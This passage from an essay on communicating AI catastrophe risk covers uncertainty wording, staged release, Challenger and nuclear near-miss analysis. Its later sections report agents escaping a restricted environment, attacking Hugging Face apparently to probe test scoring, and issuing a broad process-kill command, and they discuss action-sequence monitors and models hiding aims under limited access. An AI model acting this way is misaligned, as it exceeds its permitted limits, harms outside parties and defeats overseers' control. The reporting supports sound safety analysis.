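| Estimate with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small differences between the first two rows could be chance. Across all four experiments, a range slightly reduced trust in the number, but the sentence reduced it more than three times as much. The pattern held for immigration, which people already disagreed about. Adding only the word "estimated" left trust unchanged, apparently because readers didn't notice any uncertainty.

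The team then ran an experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9%, and another added that it was between 3.7% and 4.1%. Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but their trust in it and in the statisticians did not measurably change.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. A vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in its producers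 by 0.12. In a further British study, adding a range to a forecast of the coming week's deaths did not measurably lower trust.

These results support giving a range and suggest that "there is considerable uncertainty" is a poor substitute. Neither kind of statement increased trust, so the results don't show that candour builds trust. Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths made people trust scientists less.

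Unemployment is also very different from a catastrophe. One of the wider ranges in the experiments ran from 17,000 to 215,000, a factor of about 13, while the invented reviewer's plausible totals run from 2.5 in 100,000 to 5 in 1,000, a factor of 200. The experiments measured trust just after people had read a number, whereas the public's anger about BSE came years after the reassurance, when people had begun to die.

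### Likelihood and confidence

The climate panel also rates its confidence in a finding, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. American government climate scientists use the same system. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes their finding, made with "high confidence", that extremely hot days are "virtually certain" to become more frequent and intense as the world warms.

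The likelihood rating is an estimate of how probable the harm is, and the confidence rating shows a board how far new evidence could change that estimate. Two likelihoods can be equal even when their confidence ratings differ. For example, someone might give the same odds of rolling a six on a die known to be fair and on one that may be loaded, but seeing more rolls would change only the second estimate much.

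The panel generally gives a likelihood only when its confidence is high, according to *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*. That rule doesn't suit a harm with no track record, because confidence will nearly always be low. A developer that followed it would rarely give its board a likelihood, and the board would still have to decide. The developer should report both likelihood and confidence, even when confidence is low.

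The developer also has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. Its own figure of 2 in 100,000 assumes that its argument is right, so that figure needs a statement of confidence beside it. The first reviewer's total of 5 in 10,000 already includes the chance that the argument is wrong. If the developer labelled that total "low confidence", readers might increase it again to allow for the same doubt. It is clearer to give the second reviewer's total of 3 in 100,000 next to it and explain why the two totals differ.

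Likelihood and confidence belong in the same sentence wherever possible. The Southwood report contained both a judgement and a warning that it might be wrong, but others could easily quote the judgement without the warning.

### Six things to put in the message

1. State the harm, its size and the period. Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. As Mint's *Dario Amodei* report explains, he meant anything from severe misuse to threats to human existence, and he gave no date. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. People may doubt Hubinger's number, but they know what it refers to.
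2. Give a number or range, with the same denominator throughout. Readers can compare 2, 10 and 50 in 100,000 at a glance, which is harder with 1 in 50,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000.
3. Say how strong the evidence is and what it covers. Three thousand simulated attacks are good evidence about the people who carried them out, and weaker evidence about terrorists.
4. Name the assumption that matters most, and say how wrong it would have to be to change the decision.
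5. Say who disagrees, and by how much.
6. Say what would change the judgement. A developer that has published this in advance can later raise its estimate without appearing to confess to a cover-up.

### Rewriting "the risk is very low"

Suppose the invented developer's press office drafts "The risk is very low." The developer could defend this sentence, since every total its reviewers consider is below 1%. But the developer's safety case supports only a conditional bound, and the sentence hides that the model has not met the limit.

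The board has to make a decision, so its version starts with a recommendation:

> We recommend against releasing this model on the current terms because we have not shown that it meets our limit. The limit is a 10 in 100,000 chance per year that the model contributes to an event that kills 1,000 or more people. We estimate less than 2 in 100,000 if our assumptions hold. One reviewer puts the total risk at about 3 in 100,000, and another puts it at about 50 in 100,000 because she has more doubt about our argument. None of the 3,000 simulated attacks got past the safeguards. But if real attackers succeeded once in 200 attempts, the risk would reach the limit even if we are right about everything else. A second, independent argument for the safeguards could change our recommendation.

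The regulator has to check the claim, and needs to know where to look:

> We estimate that the chance of this model contributing to an event that kills 1,000 or more people is below 2 in 100,000 a year. The estimate covers one version of the model, used through our own service with all safeguards running, for twelve months. It assumes that our 3,000 simulated attacks resemble real ones, that there are two serious attempts a year, and that 1% of those that get past the safeguards lead to catastrophe. The last two figures are expert judgements, and our experts' highest values give 60 in 100,000. Our two reviewers put the chance at about 50 and 3 in 100,000. Our limit is 10 in 100,000, so we do not claim to have met it. A confidential annex contains both reviews, every test run and the attack methods. If we release the model, we will tell you about any third serious attempt within a year and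 any attack that gets past all three safeguards.

The public version can leave out most of the method, but not the disagreement:

> Our new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. We hired people to try to get this help, and nobody got past our safeguards in 3,000 attempts. Real attackers may be more skilled. We will release the model only if we can show that its chance of contributing to an event that kills 1,000 or more people is below 10 in 100,000 a year. We think the chance is below 2 in 100,000, but one of our two reviewers puts it at about 50 in 100,000, so we are not releasing the model in its present form. If we make it safer and decide to release it, we will publish our reasons before the release.

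The versions for the board, the regulator and the public all contain the same figures. If the developer told its board 50 and the public 2, a leaked board paper would look like proof of a cover-up, even if the developer could justify each number separately.

Some people will still call the public version alarmist. Moreno complained that Amodei's warnings don't tell Americans how AI can defend against the threats he describes. He has a point about what a warning should contain, because people who hear only about a danger can't tell whether anyone is dealing with it. The public version therefore includes what the developer has decided to do.

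### When details would help an attacker

The public version of a safety case should leave out prompts that defeat the developer's safeguards, any gap in its classifier that it hasn't yet closed, and the laboratory steps its model explains best. The developer can publish how many attacks it simulated, how many succeeded, and how much time and what training the testers had. It can often publish the details of a gap after closing it, as software developers do with many flaws.

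Secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that or security is the motive. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a test went badly, then learns that the company has withheld the result. If companies withhold 20% of good results for honest security reasons and 60% of bad ones, she should raise her estimate to about 56%.

An outside reviewer who has seen everything can reduce this suspicion without revealing secrets by stating whether the missing material would weaken the published conclusion. Readers then have to judge the reviewer. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, told the Associated Press that companies were promising to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators. He questioned whether evaluators could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence.

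A reader without access can also replace missing information with a cautious assumption. If the developer doesn't say how many different methods its testers used, the reader might assume only 30, which would put the upper bound on the yearly risk at 20 times the limit. The developer therefore has a good reason to publish the number, which would be of little use to an attacker.

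## Building a track record in stages

The invented developer has told the public that it won't release its model in its present form, partly because it lacks evidence that only real use can supply. It could get some of that evidence by letting a few people use the model, watching what happens, and admitting more people only if nothing goes wrong. The skating teacher could similarly cross the pond tied to a rope before she lets the children on. If she gets across, she knows the ice holds one adult, but she still can't be sure it will hold twenty children.

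### Starting small and deciding when to stop

The first users of a new system usually take the greatest risk, because nobody yet knows whether its designers made a serious mistake. Strigini (2025) gave an example in a workshop talk. If nine in ten new airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but one in ten has a 1 in 100 chance, a passenger on a new model's first flight faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. After 500 flights without an accident, the risk per flight falls to about 7 in a million, because a bad model would almost certainly have had an accident by then.

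The developer could therefore open its AI model to its own staff first, then to vetted laboratories, and later to paying customers. Before each stage, it should write down how many people may use the model, what staff will watch for, what must be true before the next stage begins, and who can stop the release. For example, it could expand access only if no request has got past two safeguards in three months and staff have caught at least 18 of 20 fake attacks hidden among the real requests. This is a better condition than "no serious problems", because people can argue about what counts as serious. The fake attacks are needed because three months without a reported problem might only mean that staff weren't paying attention.

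The risk has to stay within the limit during the early stages too. Suppose vetting reduces serious attempts from two a year to one every ten years. The first reviewer's total would then fall from about 5 in 10,000 a year to about 3 in 100,000, which is within the limit. But with so few attackers, the developer would learn little about how well the safeguards work against attacks. It would learn more about accidents, such as the model doing something that no user asked for.

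### How far a safe start can be stretched

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how a new airliner builds a track record in stages. The manufacturer might make 1,000 test flights before certification, while the type may eventually make 100 million or more. The tests can't show that all those flights will be safe, but together with careful design work they may justify six months of service with a few aircraft. Those six months then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

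Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how far each safe period can be extended. They start from an assessor's belief that a system has no dangerous faults, then make the most pessimistic assumption about how often it would fail if that belief is wrong.

If an assessor is 90% sure that a system is sound, then out of 100 such systems, we can expect 90 to be sound and ten to be flawed. After all 100 have run for a month, flawed systems that fail often will mostly have failed, and those that fail very rarely add little risk over the next few months. The worst case is in between, where a flawed system has about a 70% chance of surviving the month. Seven of the ten then survive it, and about six of those seven fail in the following five months. So about six of the 97 systems with a clean first month later fail,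 and the assessor can be about 94% confident of five more months without an accident.

An assessor who is only 80% sure at the start and wants 90% confidence can extend the safe period by three times its length. Bishop and colleagues apply this to self-driving test cars. A company could run one car for a month, three the next month and nine the month after. If none has an accident, those 13 vehicle-months support another 39, enough to run nine cars for about four more months.

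A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, a fivefold extension in vehicle-months lasts only about 1.45 times as long as the safe period before it, so a year without accidents supports confidence in roughly the next year and a half. A sudden increase in production shortens the period further. A single accident would destroy that confidence, which Bishop and colleagues think is reasonable so early in a car's life.

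The test cars carry up to a 10% chance of an accident at each stage, though the total over all stages can't exceed the assessor's initial 20% doubt. Such risks would be far too high for the AI developer's catastrophe. If a reviewer were 95% sure that the model couldn't cause it, a year without a catastrophe would support only about two more days of operation before the worst-case risk reached 1 in 10,000. That calculation is very pessimistic, because it assumes that a flawed model would cause a catastrophe about once a year. But if the chance were a more plausible 1% a year, the clean year would be almost no evidence of safety, reducing the reviewer's doubt only from 5% to 4.95%. So the developer needs to watch for something that happens more often than catastrophes.

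### Twenty-four successful shuttle flights

NASA introduced the Space Shuttle in very short stages. The first four flights, in 1981 and 1982, carried two astronauts with ejection seats. NASA then declared the shuttle operational and later flew crews of up to eight without ejection seats. A vehicle with a 50% chance of crashing on each flight would complete four flights without a crash about one time in 16.

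By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Challenger broke up on the 25th flight, after warnings about its booster seals. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, asked in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* why management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight when engineers put it at 1 in 100. He pointed out that at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

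The 24 clean flights gave an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 8 by the rule of three, so they could not support management's figure. NASA also had contrary evidence from a range safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets and that special care might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had no crew, and that with a crew the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

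Accounts of NASA's earlier estimate differ. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a later head of shuttle operations gave it as 1 in 10,000. A study for NASA just after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78. In 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. When the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

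In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used 30 years of experience to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. A newspaper report reproduced by Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, gives NASA's estimates of the risk per flight as 1 in 9 for the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. Orr (2015), citing Hamlin's paper, gives 1 in 12 for the first flight. If the newspaper's figures are right, the shuttle had only about a 7% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, as it did, so either NASA was lucky or its retrospective estimates are somewhat too high.

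More flights did not by themselves make the shuttle safer. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA hadn't dealt with the main causes. It fell in steps, mostly after disasters had made those causes obvious. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely say that new launch vehicles have failed far more often in their early flights than risk models predicted. The models usually describe a mature vehicle, whose early faults engineers have already found and fixed.

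The shuttle's boosters had been coming back damaged since the second flight, which was a sign of danger. The programme manager said in 2011 that there had been "no way to know at the time" how high the risk was, and he may be right about the exact figure.

### How damage came to seem normal

The boosters' rubber seals, called O-rings, were supposed to keep hot gas inside the joints, and the design did not allow for any erosion. When engineers found erosion in November 1981, they studied it, identified a likely cause and calculated that the seals would still hold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced what followed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Once NASA had formally accepted some erosion, engineers judged the next damaged seal by comparing it with the last one, and slightly worse damage seemed acceptable too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account,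 people mostly followed the rules, and each decision seemed reasonable to those who made it. She rejected the popular story that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

In Feynman's example of this reasoning, hot gas on one flight had eaten into a seal to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, which means the design has failed even though the bridge still stands. He also compared the earlier flights to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little comfort before the next.

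NASA's standards for the main engines slipped in a similar way. At first, NASA certified engines for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice that long without failure. Inspectors later found cracks in some turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA then allowed blades to run for up to 1,375 seconds, and people argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, which meant that no engine had failed. Feynman conceded that the cracks might be only a maintenance problem but doubted that anyone knew enough to be sure. A developer can guard against this by defining failure before the first stage and having someone outside the project approve any change to the definition.

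Foam had also fallen off the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights before a piece fatally damaged Columbia's wing. NASA had come to treat the foam loss mainly as a repair problem.

Some of this criticism benefits from hindsight. A machine as complicated as the shuttle produces many small faults, and NASA could never have flown it if it had stopped for every one. It needed a way to tell which faults were dangerous. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA relied mainly on a method that ranked faults by the worst harm they could cause, and made little use of probabilities.

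### Putting a number on a near miss

The nuclear industry has such a method. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues recommended that the NRC use the reactor study's techniques on real incidents, and the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme the following year. A precursor is an event that could have led to a damaged reactor core if more had gone wrong. Analysts take a model of the plant, mark whatever failed in the event as failed, and calculate the chance that the other failures needed to damage the core would have happened too. The NRC calls an event a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

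In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin metal lining held back the cooling water. Nobody was hurt, but the NRC put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Estimates like this allow a near miss to be counted as a fraction of an accident. Ten near misses in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 100 chance of core damage, would suggest a rate of about one accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

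Suppose in the invented developer's first year, an attacker gets past the model's refusals and the classifier before staff suspend the account. On the developer's original figures, staff would have missed the attacker 10% of the time, and 1% of such misses would lead to catastrophe. The near miss therefore carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, ten times the yearly limit. If the safeguards shared the weakness described earlier, an attacker who got past the first two would have about a 59% chance of getting past staff too, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 in 1,000.

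One incident can change how far a reviewer trusts the developer's argument, even though it isn't enough to establish a rate. If the argument is right, a near miss like this has about a 2% chance of happening in a year. Suppose it has a 50% chance if the argument is wrong. After the near miss, the first reviewer's probability that the argument is wrong would rise from 5% to about 57%, and her estimate of the total yearly risk would rise from 5 in 10,000 to about 60 in 10,000.

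A year without a near miss would reduce her doubt to about 2.6%. Three such years would reduce it to about 0.7%, which would bring the total risk just inside the limit. This assumes that attackers keep making two serious attempts a year. On her figures, the developer would also be over its limit throughout the three years it spent gathering this evidence. At a smaller scale it could stay within the limit, but it would see too few attacks to learn much. Developers could reduce this problem by sharing records of near misses, as nuclear operators do, so that each company learns from attacks on the others.

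### What limited use revealed in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a release that stopped at an early stage. The company gave some staff access to a model that could work on hard problems for long periods without supervision, and the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, it was supposed to share a result only on an internal channel, but it found a way out of its restricted environment and posted the result on a public website.

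OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because each action could seem harmless on its own. When OpenAI repeated a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. It then restored limited access and reported no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in the following weeks.

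Starting small worked here, but the repeated tasks are weak evidence about new kinds of failure because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those incidents in mind. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be low in severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop in that environment if it hadn't timed out. The damage might have been small anyway, but a reviewer should record that luck prevented it. Otherwise, reviewers may come to accept such commands, as happened with the eroded seals.

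OpenAI published this account on 20 July. The same day, it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code, and later said that stricter security had caused great cost and delay.

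A precursor analyst would treat the isolation as having failed and ask what was left to prevent a catastrophe. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. If so, the harm was limited partly by their goal, which may be different next time. AI developers seldom have a risk model detailed enough to turn such an incident into a probability, but they can still list which safeguards failed and raise the estimated risk for every other system that relies on those safeguards. Anthropic did a rough version of this when it raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" that summer.

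### What a small stage cannot teach

A near miss is useful only if the disaster gives some warning. A dangerous strangelet at RHIC, if one could exist, might have destroyed the Earth without any smaller accident first. Some decisions also can't be tried on a small scale. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back if problems appear later.

The bootstrapping calculation also assumes that the chance of failure stays the same from one stage to the next. Bishop and colleagues warn that summer driving is poor evidence about winter roads. An AI model with hidden aims might behave well while its access is limited and cause harm only when it has more, so a clean record at the early stages could be misleading.

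Each new model also makes part of the old record obsolete. Bishop and colleagues say that a developer can still use an earlier version's record if it can show that the changes did not reduce safety. That is hard to show for AI. For example, OpenAI's earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their restricted environment, so their good behaviour was weak evidence of how a more persistent model would behave.

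Even when the old record applies, it may not help much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle moved to new conditions. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the vehicle is safe enough, and fairly sure that the new conditions are no harder. Two hundred driving situations without a failure under the new conditions raise that confidence to 84%. Adding 1,000 from the old conditions raises it to only about 90%, and further evidence from the old conditions would add very little.

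### Competition and common thresholds

Time is also a problem. The invented developer would need three years without a near miss, but a company whose rivals release new models every few months will be reluctant to wait that long. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was making decisions such as its September pause in training without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

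To reduce this pressure, OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that developers prove their safeguards before each new capability threshold. The proposal would apply stages to building models as well as releasing them, which goes further than the company's own guidelines on safety cases for training runs. The first threshold is based on monitoring, which is a sensible place to start because a developer learns nothing from a stage if it can't see what its model is doing. The proposal would also need a minimum period of use between thresholds, or companies could pass several of them before building any track record.

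According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, the company accepts that applying the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". It has not settled how anyone would enforce them or what governments would do. The main proposed measure of capability is perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its scores over time, but outsiders can't check them because it calculated them with internal code. A company could pass a threshold without its rivals or a regulator being able to tell.
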